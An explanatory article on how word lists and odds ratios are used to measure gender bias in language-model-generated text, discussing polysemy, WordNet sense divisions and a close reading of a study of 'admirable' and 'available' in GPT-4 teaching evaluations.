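# Words with several meanings and the limits of word lists in measuring language model bias

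## How word lists are used to measure bias

Large language models write reference letters, résumés, advertisements and other text about people, and researchers want to know whether the models write differently about women and men, or about other social groups. A common method is to count words from a word list, or lexicon, in which each word has a fixed category or score. A program finds the listed words in texts about each group, and the researcher compares the totals. These measures, called lexicon-based metrics, take little computation, and anyone can repeat them. They need only the finished text, so they work on models whose inner workings are secret. However, a word keeps the same category or score even when its meaning changes from sentence to sentence, so "warm" adds the same amount to the count whether it describes a colleague or a climate.

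In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) define "social bias" as unequal treatment or outcomes rooted in history and in unequal power between groups. They distinguish representational harm, such as portraying a group through stereotypes or insults, from allocational harm, which is unequal access to jobs, loans or other opportunities. Word lists address portrayal, where bias means a systematic difference in how generated texts describe people of different groups.

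*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) separates unequal decisions from biased wording by task, treating résumé screening as a case of the first and reference letters as a case of the second. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested screening by having six models act as recruiters and score candidates from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.82 points lower when the job posting used assertive language than when it used cooperative language; for men the drop was 0.26 points and not statistically significant. Because the output is a number, this gap can be measured without interpreting any words, as a reference letter would require.

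### From texts to a score

Studies differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps.

1. Researchers ask a model for matched texts and change only the group. One prompt requests a letter for Kelly, the next an otherwise identical letter for Joseph.
2. A program splits the texts into words and often keeps only nouns and adjectives, which carry much of the description.
3. The program looks each word up in a ready-made list, or else compares how often the word occurs in the two sets of texts.
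4. It adds up the results for each text or each group.
5. The researchers test whether the gap between the groups is larger than chance would produce.

For a ready-made list, the arithmetic in the middle comes down to one formula. The score of a text $T$ is

$$S(T) = \sum_{w} v(w)\, n(w,T)$$

where $n(w,T)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the text and $v(w)$ is the value of the word in the list. Suppose a list gives "warm" and "kind" a value of +1 and "assertive" a value of −1. A letter with two occurrences of "warm", one of "kind" and one of "assertive" scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Researchers usually divide by the number of words or texts, since long texts would otherwise score higher merely for being long. The measure of bias is then the difference between the average scores of the two groups.

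The count $n(w,T)$ depends on the text, but the value $v(w)$ is the same in every text. The method relies on the assumption that each occurrence of a word, meaning each time it appears in a sentence, contributes as much as any other occurrence of that word.

### Lists fixed in advance

*Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) describes two forms of lexicon-based metric. One checks words against a compiled list, such as a list of harmful words. The other gives each word a precomputed score.

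*HONEST* (Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, 2021) combined 15 sentence openings with 28 words for people to make 420 unfinished sentences in each of six languages, such as "The woman dreams of being a". Language models completed the sentences, and a program looked up the completions in HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of hurtful words. The HONEST score is the share of completions that contain a listed word. Across the models of that time, the share was 4.3 per cent. Completions about women referred to sexual promiscuity 9 per cent of the time, and completions about men referred to homosexuality 4 per cent of the time.

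The results of that study depended heavily on the word list. Words from the "derogatory" category appeared more often for men (12.3 per cent) than for women (9.2 per cent), which Nozza and colleagues attribute to gaps in the lexicon. The Italian part contains *buffone*, *cretino* and *zotico* (clown, moron, lout) but lacks the feminine forms. The completion "he is gay" also counts as a hit, although they concede that the sentence is not necessarily hurtful.

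Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, used both forms. BOLD is a collection of 23,679 prompts cut from the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences, which a model then continues. For "gender polarity", the simpler of two versions counts nine masculine words (he, him, man, boys and so on) against nine feminine ones and labels the text by whichever side has more. This is a word list at its safest, since "she" refers to a female in nearly every sentence where it occurs. A second metric starts from psychologists' ratings of words for qualities such as dominance, joy or fear. A neural network extends the ratings to unrated words, and a weighted average turns them into a score for the text:

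$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(w_i)\, w_i^2}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Here $w_i$ is the rating of the $i$-th word. Three words rated 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2 have a plain average of 0.23, but the formula gives 0.55. Squaring the ratings keeps many neutral words from outweighing the few expressive ones. It also means that a strongly rated word used in an unexpected sense distorts the score more than a mildly rated one.

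Dhamala and colleagues measured sentiment with VADER, a program that starts from fixed word values and then applies rules for the surrounding text, so even in 2021 some scores were not pure word counts. They also collected ratings from crowd workers and reported that their metrics agreed with human judgement. This supports using word values, at least for broad qualities such as positive or negative tone.

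Studies of gender bias often use lists of agentic and communal words. Agentic words present a person as achieving and leading, while communal words present a person as caring and supporting. The distinction comes from social psychology, where researchers had applied it to letters of recommendation written by people. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to letters written by language models. The paper cites research in which agentic language makes a candidate seem more hirable. Its agentic list has ten entries, including "ambitio\*", "independen\*" and "force", where the asterisk stands for any ending. Its communal list has twelve, including "help", "kind", "warm" and "assist". Some words appear on more than one of the paper's nine lists. "Warm" and "kind" are both communal and feminine, and "force" is both agentic and masculine, so when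 results for two categories agree, it may be partly because the lists share words.

### The odds ratio and lists derived from the texts

A researcher can also do without a list and let the texts supply one. The usual tool is the odds ratio. Let $m$ be the number of times an adjective occurs in texts about men and $M$ the number of all adjectives there, and let $f$ and $F$ be the same counts for women. Then

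$$OR = \frac{m/(M-m)}{f/(F-f)}$$

If "warm" makes up 30 of 1,000 adjectives in letters about men and 60 of 1,000 in letters about women, the odds are 30/970 and 60/940, and the odds ratio is about 0.48. A ratio of 1 means no difference, above 1 means the word is relatively more common in letters about men, and below 1 means it is relatively more common in letters about women. The researcher ranks all the adjectives by ratio and takes those with the highest ratios as the "salient" words for men and those with the lowest as the "salient" words for women.

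The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to guess beforehand which words will matter. Its statistical weakness is that rare words can rank at the top on very little evidence. In two sets of 10,000 adjectives, a word that occurs 5 times in one set and once in the other has a ratio of about 5, and so does a word that occurs 500 times in one and 100 times in the other. The counts $m$ and $f$ are also counts of spellings, so all occurrences of "warm" go into one total whatever each of them meant, as they do with a list fixed in advance.

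Wan and colleagues used the odds ratio in two ways. First, they asked ChatGPT for 120 letters about Kelly or Joseph, varying only the age and occupation. Ratios for single words would have been unreliable with so few letters, so they computed one for each of their nine fixed word categories. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.25 for masculine words, 0.91 for communal words and 0.85 for feminine words. All four lean in the stereotyped direction, but none strongly, and the paper doesn't report confidence intervals for them.

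The second experiment was much bigger and is a clear example of a derived list. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and swapped names and pronouns to produce a male and a female version of each. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters from these biographies, and Alpaca, an open model, wrote 4,228. A program extracted every noun and adjective and ranked them by odds ratio. The ten adjectives that leaned most towards women in ChatGPT's letters included "warm", "emotional" and "stunning", but also "weekly" and "multi", which was probably part of a hyphenated word that the software had split.

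Other words in the ranking run against the stereotype. "Kind", which is on the communal list, was among the top ten adjectives for men. "Force", which is on the agentic list, was among the top ten nouns for women, and one of the sample letters calls an actress "a true force to be reckoned with". Wan and colleagues then picked the salient words that fitted their nine categories and ran an association test on those alone, to check whether they lay close to stereotyped words in a map of word meanings. The result was positive for both models, but this selection had already excluded words outside the categories that might have weakened the pattern.

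Besides counting words, the researchers used a classifier that labels whole sentences. For both models, it also labeled significantly more sentences as agentic in the letters for men. These findings apply to the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Alpaca, which newer models have since replaced, but the procedure is still in use.

A fixed word list and one derived from the texts being studied can give opposite impressions of those texts. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German résumés from 30 real job profiles, each combined with 40 names. They removed the names, neutralised the gendered word forms and trained a simple word-based classifier to predict whether the name had been male or female. It was right for 82.5 per cent of the résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The most predictive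 word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which was associated with female names. When the researchers applied established lists of agentic and communal words to the résumés, they found no consistent gender difference.

The fixed lists missed a strong signal because nobody had thought to put *Fachkraft* on them. But the derived words did not necessarily reveal a stereotype, since a preference between two words for "specialist" may or may not mean anything to a reader. Leininger and colleagues warn that being able to recover gender from a résumé is not direct evidence of discrimination in hiring.

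### The same procedure in 2026

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, used the same nine categories, with adapted word lists, to audit short messages about energy policy that three models wrote for men and women of different ages. In a first round of 48 messages, the ratio for agentic words was 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama 3.3 and 4.20 for Mistral Large. These apparently large differences rest on only 16 messages per model, each about 50 words long. Islam treats this round as a diagnostic baseline and relies mainly on a second round of 1,320 messages.

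Islam also modifies the plain odds ratio by adding 1 to each count, a standard correction called smoothing that prevents division by zero. In the paper's worked example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives for men and 10 of 600 for women. The corrected odds are 26/476 and 11/591, which give a ratio of about 2.93, but the paper gives 2.47. For whole categories, Islam measures each one against the total of listed words instead of all words, so each category's ratio depends on the counts in the others. Suppose there were only two categories, and texts for both groups contained 10 communal words, but texts for men had 20 agentic words and texts for women had 10. Before smoothing, the communal ratio would be 0.5, which suggests less communal language for men even though the communal counts are equal.

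The lists derived in the larger round were much like those of 2023. "Warm" again leaned towards women, in GPT-4o's messages. In Llama's messages, "midwest" was among the top adjectives for men and "northeastern" among those for women, although the prompts had named every region equally often for both. "Independent" also leaned towards women in Llama's messages, although the stem "independen\*" is on the agentic list.

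One sample message that GPT-4o wrote for men over 65 urges them to embrace "energy independence" by "supporting oil and gas". The first phrase matches "independen\*" and counts as agentic. The second matches "support\*", which is on Islam's list of feminine words, and repeats wording from the prompt. Neither phrase describes the men's character, because the first refers to a country's independence and the second to support for an industry.

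## Ways in which one word can say different things

In GPT-4o's message about energy policy, "independence" and "supporting" had their ordinary meanings but did not describe the men. "Warm", by contrast, has different meanings in "a warm climate" and "a warm colleague". A list with a separate entry for each meaning could exclude "warm" in "a warm climate", but it would still count "independence" in "energy independence".

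### Different meanings with the same spelling

Homonymy is when unrelated meanings share a form, as when "mean" describes an unkind supervisor in "mean supervisor" and an average in "mean score". A program that counted unkind words would badly overcount them in a text full of mean scores, but such words are fairly rare. *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024), a survey of work in linguistics, psychology and computing, cites an estimate that about 4 per cent of English words have unrelated meanings.

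Polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings, or senses, is much more common. "Warm" is polysemous because its sense of friendliness comes from its sense of temperature by metaphor. Other senses arise by metonymy, in which a word for one thing is applied to something closely connected with it, as when "healthy" describes a breakfast as well as a child. One estimate in the survey is that 40 per cent of frequent English words are polysemous, and some scholars think that nearly all nouns, verbs and adjectives are. Such figures depend on how finely one divides meanings. Peter Gilliver compiled 645 meanings for "run" while revising the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

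The distinction between homonymy and polysemy is unclear. "Kind" in "a kind teacher" and "kind" in "a kind of teacher" share an origin, but hardly any speakers notice the connection now. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, a textbook chapter by Paul Kroeger, advises against relying on a word's history to decide what it means today. The distinction hardly matters for a word count, because a program that matches only spelling will score both phrases as communal.

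The two uses of "kind" also differ in part of speech. As LibreTexts points out, a single sense can have only one part of speech, so a noun and a verb with the same spelling must have different senses. Sometimes the difference is slight, as between "to support" and "her support", but in other cases the evaluation disappears or reverses. "Driven" is praise in "a driven student" and a plain verb form in "a student driven to the airport". The list of agentic words that Wan and colleagues used includes "force". That label fits "a force in her field", but in "budget cuts may force her to resign" the woman has no control over events. Software that labels parts of speech can catch many of these cases before the words are counted.

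Some words have additional senses in specialist fields. An "aggressive" tumour grows and spreads fast, so the word does not describe the oncologist in a letter that mentions her work on aggressive tumours. In statistics, a "significant" result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, though the effect may be tiny. Mathematicians call some proofs "elegant", but it is harder to say whether that is a technical sense or the everyday one applied to an argument.

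### One meaning, different information about the person

A student may write that a teacher was impressive or that her slides were impressive. The word means the same in both sentences, but only the first describes the teacher. Praise for the slides may still reflect well on her if she made them herself. Whether it should count depends on the target meaning, which is what the researcher wants an occurrence of the word to show. Researchers studying how a model describes people's characters would exclude praise for the slides, while those studying overall praise might include it.

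Even when a word describes the person, it can describe different things about them. A "good teacher" may be good at explaining or good at keeping order. A "supportive" colleague may lend money or listen to complaints. LibreTexts calls this indeterminacy, meaning that the word has one sense but leaves some feature open, as "cousin" leaves open the person's sex. Languages differ in what they leave open. English "carry" covers every manner of carrying, while Tzeltal, a Mayan language, reportedly has twenty-five verbs for it, including one for carrying in the mouth and one for carrying on the head.

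Many evaluative words are also vague, meaning there is no exact point at which they begin to apply. Einstein was a genius, but people who agree on every fact of a gifted colleague's career may still disagree about whether she is one. The standard depends on the comparison group, so a man who is tall for a gymnast may be short for a professional basketball player. It can also depend on the social group of the person described.

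Finally, a sentence can contain a word for a quality without saying that anyone has it. "She is not ambitious" denies it, "we hope to find someone ambitious" expresses a wish, and "her former manager called her ambitious" reports an opinion that the writer may not share. "Ambitious" has its usual sense in all of these sentences, and a plain word count scores each the same as "she is ambitious". Quotations are the hardest to judge, because a writer who quotes praise in a reference letter usually agrees with it but may quote an insult only to reject it.

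### Tests for separate senses

Linguists tell a second sense of a word from a new application of an old one by relying on the idea that, in ordinary speech, each use of a word has only one of its senses. A sentence that needs two senses at once sounds like a joke, as in this example from LibreTexts: "On his fishing trip, he caught three trout and a cold." This effect, called zeugma, suggests that catching a fish and catching a cold involve different senses of "catch".

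Another test for whether a word has more than one sense is to leave it out the second time. "John saw her duck, and so did Bill" can mean that both men saw a bird, or that both saw a woman lower her head. It cannot mean that John saw the bird and Bill saw the movement, so "duck" has two senses. "John is my cousin, and so is Mary" is normal even though one cousin is male and the other female, which supports a single sense of "cousin".

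A speaker can also affirm and deny a word with two senses in the same sentence. An old woman can say that her sons and daughters are no longer children but are still her children, because "child" can mean a young person or somebody's offspring. Different opposites can suggest different senses, as with "light", whose opposite is "heavy" in one sense and "dark" in another. This clue is less reliable, however, and the linguist Alan Cruse, whom the chapter cites, warned that context can limit the suitable opposites even for a word with one sense.

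None of these tests gives a clear yes or no. Haber and Poesio give the example "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking though yellowed with age", which linguists have marked as doubtful. Adding "still" before "thought provoking" makes the sentence acceptable, although "dissertation" refers to both a text and a stack of paper in each version. Haber also asked volunteers to rate sentences that apply two descriptions to one word. The average acceptability rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 when both descriptions needed the same sense, 0.64 when they needed related senses and 0.41 when they needed unrelated meanings. This order matches the theory, but related senses fall in the middle, so one person's judgment of one sentence is weak evidence.

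### "Admirable" and "available"

With that caution, we can try the tests on two adjectives that may appear in praise of a teacher, starting with "admirable". "His proofs and her patience are both admirable" sounds natural, and so does "Her patience is admirable, and so is her handwriting". This suggests that "admirable" has one sense, roughly "deserving admiration", which applies to very different qualities. "Her lectures are admirable, but they are not admirable" sounds like a contradiction. A speaker could explain that the content is admirable and the delivery is not, but would still be using the word in the same sense to judge two aspects of the lectures. The contradiction test therefore needs particular care with evaluative words.

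"Available" is a better candidate for polysemy. "The flat and its owner are both available" is a joke if it means that the owner is single. "Tom is available on Friday, but he isn't available" can be true if Tom has a free evening and a partner. The difference between being free to meet and being ready for use is less clear. "The room and the technician are both available on Monday" sounds normal, even though the room is ready for use and the technician has no other appointment. However, "usable" can replace "available" for the room but hardly for the technician, which is evidence for two senses.

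Dictionaries offer evidence about how many senses a word has, but they do not settle the question. The most important one for computing is WordNet, a database developed at Princeton University that gives each sense its own set of synonyms. Litscape's *Definition of admirable* reprints WordNet's entry for the word, which lists two senses, although the tests suggested one. The first is "deserving of the highest esteem or admiration", and its examples include a young professor, the precision of trains and a man's health. The second is "inspiring admiration or approval", with generosity and graciousness as the example.

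The two definitions of "admirable" distinguish deserving admiration from receiving it. This is a real difference, since good work can go unnoticed, but it doesn't support treating one sense as competence and the other as kindness, because proofs and patience can each both deserve and receive admiration. Infoplease's *Definition and meaning of admirable*, which also reproduces WordNet, gives each sense its own opposite, "contemptible" for the first and "displeasing" for the second. Separate opposites are normally evidence of separate senses, but these fit WordNet's own examples badly, since "contemptible precision" and "displeasing generosity" are both strange phrases.

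Other dictionaries divide *admirable* differently or not at all. Merriam-Webster gives one current sense, "deserving the highest esteem", and an obsolete one, "exciting wonder". Its examples include an achievement, a woman's loyalty and the way she helps an elderly neighbour, so the current sense covers praise for both success and care. Dictionary.com has two entries. The American one separates being worthy of admiration from being "excellent; first-rate". The British one, from the Collins dictionary, has a single sense, "deserving or inspiring admiration", which combines the meanings that WordNet separates. If there were an obvious boundary between senses of "admirable", lexicographers would probably have agreed on it.

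WordNet has three senses of "available", as Litscape's *Definition of available* shows. The word can mean accessible and ready for use, like a fire extinguisher; not busy, like someone who is "available for comment"; or convenient for use, like a house that is free after July 1. The 2024 version of Open English Wordnet, a successor to WordNet, keeps the third sense separate and lists "usable" as a synonym. Dictionary.com's *available* has one sense for people who are "free or willing to do something" and another for people who are single.

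The senses of "available" are clearly related. HyperDic's *available* gives the Spanish *disponible* both for things that are accessible and for people who are not busy, and unrelated meanings seldom share a translation. Still, the dictionaries agree much better on "available" than on "admirable", because each lists one sense for a person with time to spare and another for an object within reach.

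A list with numbered senses could therefore separate some uses of "available", such as a teacher who is free after class and slides that anyone can download. It probably could not separate uses of "admirable", because the difference between admirable proofs and admirable patience comes from the nouns. Even for "available", the numbers would be only a rough guide. WordNet's first sense covers people as well as things, since it groups "available candidates" with the fire extinguisher. Its example for "not busy" describes a man who was "available and willing", which implies that having time and being willing to help differ. A student who writes that a teacher "was always available" is usually praising her willingness, and WordNet has no separate sense for that.

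### Where the variation comes from

Linguists and psychologists disagree about what speakers have in their heads when they use such words. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed in 1963 that the mental dictionary lists every sense of a word separately, much as WordNet does. This is the simplest explanation of polysemy, but it implies that readers must choose among many combinations of senses. A sentence with five ambiguous words of three senses each has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, yet people find the right one without noticing the others. The theory also needs a rule for when two uses differ enough to be listed separately, and nobody has found a convincing one.

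The opposite view is monosemy, the idea that a word has one general meaning and the context fills in the rest. Charles Ruhl defended it in *On Monosemy* (1989). He argued that linguists should start by assuming a single meaning and accept several only when the evidence requires it, because much of what dictionaries list as separate senses comes from the surrounding words. Fodor later took this view of the verb "keep". The linguist Ray Jackendoff thought that "keep the change" and "keep the crowd happy" must involve different senses, but Fodor replied that only the contexts differ.

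Related theories also give each word one entry but differ in how much it contains. In some, the entry is only a core meaning that all uses share. In James Pustejovsky's theory the entry is rich, and for a noun it includes what the thing is made of, how it came about and what it is for. This could explain much about evaluative adjectives. If the entry for "knife" includes the purpose of cutting, then a "good knife" is one that cuts well, and "good" needs no special sense for knives.

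On a third view, differences in meaning come in degrees. Two uses of a word can be almost the same, moderately different or unrelated, and any line between senses is partly a matter of convenience.

Haber and Poesio report experiments that favour each of these positions. Klein and Murphy (2001) had people memorise phrases such as "liberal paper" and later asked whether they had seen the word "paper". People recognised the word 79 per cent of the time when they saw it in the same phrase, 64 per cent when it had the same sense in a new phrase (as in "daily paper") and 56 per cent when it had a different sense (as in "shredded paper"). Klein and Murphy concluded that people store the senses separately. But Klepousniotou and colleagues later found that some of the words treated as polysemous in that study were homonyms. They redid the work with better-controlled words and found that repeating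 the dominant sense sped up responses only for words whose senses were not too close.

Frazier and Rayner (1990) recorded eye movements while people read sentences containing an ambiguous word. Readers slowed down when they learned only at the end of the sentence whether a "pitcher" was a jug or a baseball player, but not when they learned only at the end whether a "newspaper" was an object or a company. This suggests that people can leave related senses undecided, as they could if both belonged to one entry. However, when the clue came first, people took longer to read the less common sense of "newspaper", so they sometimes do commit to a sense.

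The evidence that a word's uses differ in meaning by degrees comes mainly from ratings. Haber and Poesio collected nearly 18,000 judgements of similarity and acceptability. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.89 for two uses of a word in the same sense, 0.73 for two related senses and 0.17 for two unrelated meanings. Trott and Bergen (2021), with 112 words and a scale from 0 to 4, found medians of 4, 2 and 0 for the same three categories. The order is the same, but in the first study the rating for related senses is close to the rating for the same sense, and in the second it is halfway between the other two. Haber and Poesio suspect that word order explains the difference, because their sentences put the ambiguous word before the words that clarify its meaning and Trott and Bergen's usually put it after them.

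The wording of the question also affects how people rate meanings. Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2009) asked people how well each WordNet definition fitted a word in a sentence, and the answers clustered at the ends of the scale. When they asked how similar two uses of a word were, people chose the middle more often. So meanings may seem to differ by degree partly because of the task. Each experiment had only three raters, so it is hard to generalise from the results.

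Haber and Poesio conclude that a mixed theory fits best, in which related senses share an entry but the entry has some structure, with some senses close together and others far apart. They are not neutral, since some of the evidence is their own, but studies by other groups point in the same direction. A more serious limitation for the study of bias is that nearly all of this work concerns nouns such as "paper" and "newspaper", so it is largely a guess whether evaluative adjectives behave the same way.

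### Does the dispute matter for measuring bias?

For most purposes, it doesn't matter which of the three theories is right. A researcher who compares letters about women and men needs to know what each occurrence of a word conveys about the person, not how the writer's or reader's mind stores the word. Supporters of all three theories accept that "available" conveys something different about a teacher than about her slides. The dispute becomes relevant when the researcher has to decide how to improve the count.

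If senses are separate and easy to recognise, a better list is enough. The formula for a text's score then needs a value for each sense $s$ of a word $w$:

$$S(T) = \sum_{w}\sum_{s} v(w,s)\, n(w,s,T)$$

Here $n(w,s,T)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in text $T$ with sense $s$. Suppose a letter says that a teacher was available after class and available at weekends, and that her slides were available online. A list that gives 1 to the "not busy" sense and 0 to the others yields a score of 2, while a plain word count yields 3. Now suppose the letter calls her proofs admirable and her patience admirable, and the researcher wants to count praise for caring qualities. The right score is 1. If "admirable" has one sense, both occurrences get the same value, so the score is 2 if that value is 1, and 0 if it is 0. A value of 0.5 would give the right score here, but it would also give 1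 to a letter that called only her proofs admirable and her slides admirable, where the right score is 0.

The formula also depends on a person or an automatic tagger assigning the senses reliably. Haber and Poesio report that people who label texts with WordNet's senses agree only 67 to 78 per cent of the time. With broader groups of senses, agreement often reaches 90 per cent or more. Broader groups are therefore safer, as long as they don't merge uses the researcher wants to keep apart.

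If variation comes in degrees, people can rate each occurrence on a scale instead. Bruera, Zamani and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy through the lens of psycholinguistic variables*, did this for 25 nouns in 100 short phrases. In "open the book", for example, the book is an object, while in "explain the book" it is the content. Twenty-five volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how concrete the noun was in each phrase and how strongly it involved sight, touch and the other senses. The concreteness ratings, averaged over all 25 volunteers, had a reliability of 0.924, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The standard conversion gives a reliability of only about 0.33 for a single volunteer, so a bias study with two or three raters should expect much lower reliability. The phrases were also chosen to be clearly abstract or clearly concrete, so the study is better evidence that people can rate such differences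 than that meanings shade into one another.

A bias researcher could use the method to ask how strongly each use of "available" presents a teacher as supportive. For "admirable", the researcher can more simply record which noun the adjective describes to find out whether a model praises women for their patience and men for their proofs. That record would be necessary under any of the three theories.

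## "Admirable" and "available" in teaching evaluations written by GPT-4

A word count linked "admirable" to men and "available" to women in a set of teaching evaluations written by GPT-4. Huang (2024), in *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, then read the words in context and recorded what they described. The paper gives the results of both the count and the reading, so readers can work out how much difference the reading made.

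### How the study worked

Huang asked GPT-4 for short evaluations of a university teacher, written from a student's perspective. The prompts described the teacher as either "Mary Woods, a female instructor" or "John Woods, a male instructor". The six subjects were the three with the most male students (computer science, engineering and economics) and the three with the most female students (foreign languages, psychology and education). GPT-4 answered each of the 12 prompts 30 times, which gave 360 evaluations, or 60 for each subject.

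Thirty answers to one prompt give a fair idea of what GPT-4 writes about Mary Woods, but every woman in the study has that name, so the results can't show whether it writes the same way about a woman named Susan or Fatima. The prompts also state the teacher's gender, and the results might have been different if GPT-4 had needed to infer it from the name.

The program spaCy picked out the adjectives. For each subject, Huang then divided each adjective's odds for men by its odds for women to get an odds ratio. Huang called the ten adjectives with the highest ratios "salient" for men and the ten with the lowest "salient" for women. In most subjects the typical adjective was about equally common for both genders, so these lists show the extremes of a fairly balanced vocabulary.

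### What the filter removed

Before ranking the adjectives, Huang dropped those with fewer than three mentions and those with an odds ratio below 0.1 or above 10. A minimum number of mentions is sensible, although three is very few. The limits on the ratio are harder to defend. Huang set them because a word can get an extreme ratio by appearing often for one gender and never for the other, which may be an accident. But a word that GPT-4 often uses for women and never for men is the clearest difference a word count can find.

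The table shows how the filter treats several possible counts, assuming that the evaluations of men and women contain the same large number of adjectives. The odds ratio is then close to the ratio of the two counts.

| Case | Men | Women | Odds ratio | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Admirable" in engineering | 6 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| "Admirable", had all seven been for men | 7 | 0 | Infinite | No |
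| "Available" in engineering (probable counts) | 2 | 14 | 0.14 | Yes |
| "Available", had one more of the 16 been for women | 1 | 15 | 0.07 | No |
| A word with three mentions | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

Both words that Huang went on to read were therefore one occurrence away from being filtered out. If GPT-4 had called Mary Woods's teaching "impressive" instead of "admirable" that one time, "admirable" would have appeared only in evaluations of men, and the filter would have removed it for being too one-sided.

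Huang does not list the discarded words, so readers cannot tell how many strongly gendered adjectives the study lost. Smoothing the counts, as Islam did, would have avoided the infinite ratios, and counts of 7 and 0 would have given a ratio of about 8. Yet the filter keeps a word that occurs twice for men and once for women, even though three occurrences cannot be split more evenly.

### Adjectives that may not describe the teacher

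In engineering, the salient adjectives for men were "admirable", "well", "intellectual", "sure", "thorough", "tangible", "many", "exemplary", "online" and "same". Those for women were "available", "active", "proficient", "great", "new", "inclusive", "comfortable", "outstanding", "supportive" and "pedagogical".

Several words on the men's list probably have nothing to do with John Woods's qualities. "Many", "same" and "online" rarely describe a person. "Sure" may come from phrases such as "he makes sure that", and "well" from compounds such as "well-prepared", which appears in one of the sentences Huang prints. The list for men in foreign languages includes "other", "more", "several" and "little".

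Such words get into the results because grammar software usually classes them as adjectives. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* cover a collection of grammatically labelled English web texts. The ten most frequent adjectives there include "other", "many", "more", "same", "few" and "little", and 193 of the 195 occurrences of the form "many" are labelled as adjectives. These labels are reasonable as grammar, but a researcher who wants descriptions of people has to remove these words separately.

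Other adjectives on the lists may describe the course rather than the teacher. "Difficult" is on the men's list for computer science and "complicated" is on the men's list for education. Calling a teacher difficult is a criticism, but saying that a teacher can explain difficult ideas is a compliment. Similarly, one of the printed sentences about Mary Woods praises her for making "complicated theoretical concepts" easier to grasp.

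The lists for different subjects also contradict one another. "Intellectual" leans towards men in engineering and towards women in economics, while "outstanding" leans towards men in computer science and towards women in engineering. Of the 27 adjectives listed for more than one subject, 18 switch from one gender to the other. About 15 would switch if each word leaned at random in each subject, since 22 of the words appear on two lists and have a one-half chance of switching, and five appear on three lists and have a three-quarters chance. At least for the listed words, then, a word's leaning in one subject doesn't predict its leaning in another.

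Huang's own interpretation is better because it relies on groups of words. Huang sorted the adjectives by hand into three themes. Words for excellence were about evenly distributed, words for entertainment leaned towards men, and words for approachability and support leaned towards women. The last pattern is the most convincing. "Available", "supportive", "inclusive", "encouraging", "accessible", "empathetic" and "helpful" all appear on women's lists, two of them in two subjects, and none appears on a men's list. The evidence for entertainment is weaker. One of Huang's examples of a masculine word is "provoking", which is probably half of "thought-provoking" and is also on the women's list for computer science. Huang concedes that sorting words into themes is subjective.

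### What the sentences contained

Huang read only the 23 sentences in the engineering evaluations that contained "admirable" (seven) or "available" (16). For each, Huang recorded what the word referred to and whether the remark was positive or negative.

"Admirable" occurred six times for John Woods and once for Mary Woods. In the printed examples about him, it describes his commitment to his students' success and his mastery of engineering principles. Another printed sentence applies it to his dedication to teaching, his expertise and his commitment to students. Huang labels these uses commitment, competence and teaching. For Mary Woods, the word describes her teaching style.

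Huang sees this as a sign that GPT-4 may be less likely to praise women's intellect and dedication. One sentence about a woman is far too little evidence for that conclusion, since it can hardly cover every quality mentioned in six sentences about a man. GPT-4 may also have praised Mary Woods's expertise using different words. "Proficient" and "outstanding" are on the women's list for engineering, but Huang did not read the sentences that contain them.

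Reading the sentences shows that "admirable" is a poor indicator of agentic language. Two of the three printed sentences about John Woods praise his commitment to students, which is closer to caring than to leading. Huang nevertheless concludes that the two adjectives fit the pattern of describing men as agentic and women as communal. The printed sentences support the part about women much better than the part about men.

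Huang classed 14 of the 16 occurrences of "available" as approachability, 12 about Mary Woods and two about John Woods. In one, Mary Woods makes herself available for questions outside class, and in another John Woods is "always available and willing to help". The other two occurrences were about when course materials were ready. One was praise for a teacher who made "her lecture materials and assignments" available in good time, and the other was a suggestion that materials could be available "a bit earlier".

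The second of these sentences contains no "he" or "she", but Huang writes that the negative use referred to a woman. If so, both sentences about materials concern Mary Woods, and the original count for "available" was 14 for women and 2 for men. Removing these two sentences, where the word has a different meaning, leaves 12 to 2 and lowers women's share of the occurrences from 87.5 per cent to 85.7 per cent. Reading the sentences therefore largely confirms the original count.

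Huang's two categories for "available" match the dictionaries' division between people and objects, so a program that identified the word's sense could probably have sorted the sentences the same way. But it could not have distinguished the compliment about materials from the complaint, because "available" has the same sense in both.

### Could chance explain the differences?

Even if GPT-4 had no preference, seven occurrences of a word would sometimes split 6 to 1. An exact binomial test gives the probability that tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction. For "admirable" it is

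$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{7}{0} + \binom{7}{1}}{2^7} = \frac{16}{128} = 0.125$$

One word in eight would do as well by luck, which is weak evidence. For the 12 to 2 split of "available" in the sense of approachability, the same calculation gives

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{14}{0} + \binom{14}{1} + \binom{14}{2}}{2^{14}} = \frac{212}{16384} \approx 0.013$$

The full count of 14 to 2 would give about 0.004. Reading the occurrences weakened the evidence a little, mainly because it left fewer to compare.

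These calculations assume that "available" had an equal chance of appearing for either teacher and that its occurrences are independent. Each teacher had 30 engineering evaluations, but if those of Mary Woods were longer, a fair coin would be the wrong comparison. If 12 different evaluations of Mary Woods each used "available" once, then 40 per cent of her evaluations mentioned her approachability in this way. If four evaluations used the word three times each, the evidence would be much weaker. Huang does not report how many evaluations used the word.

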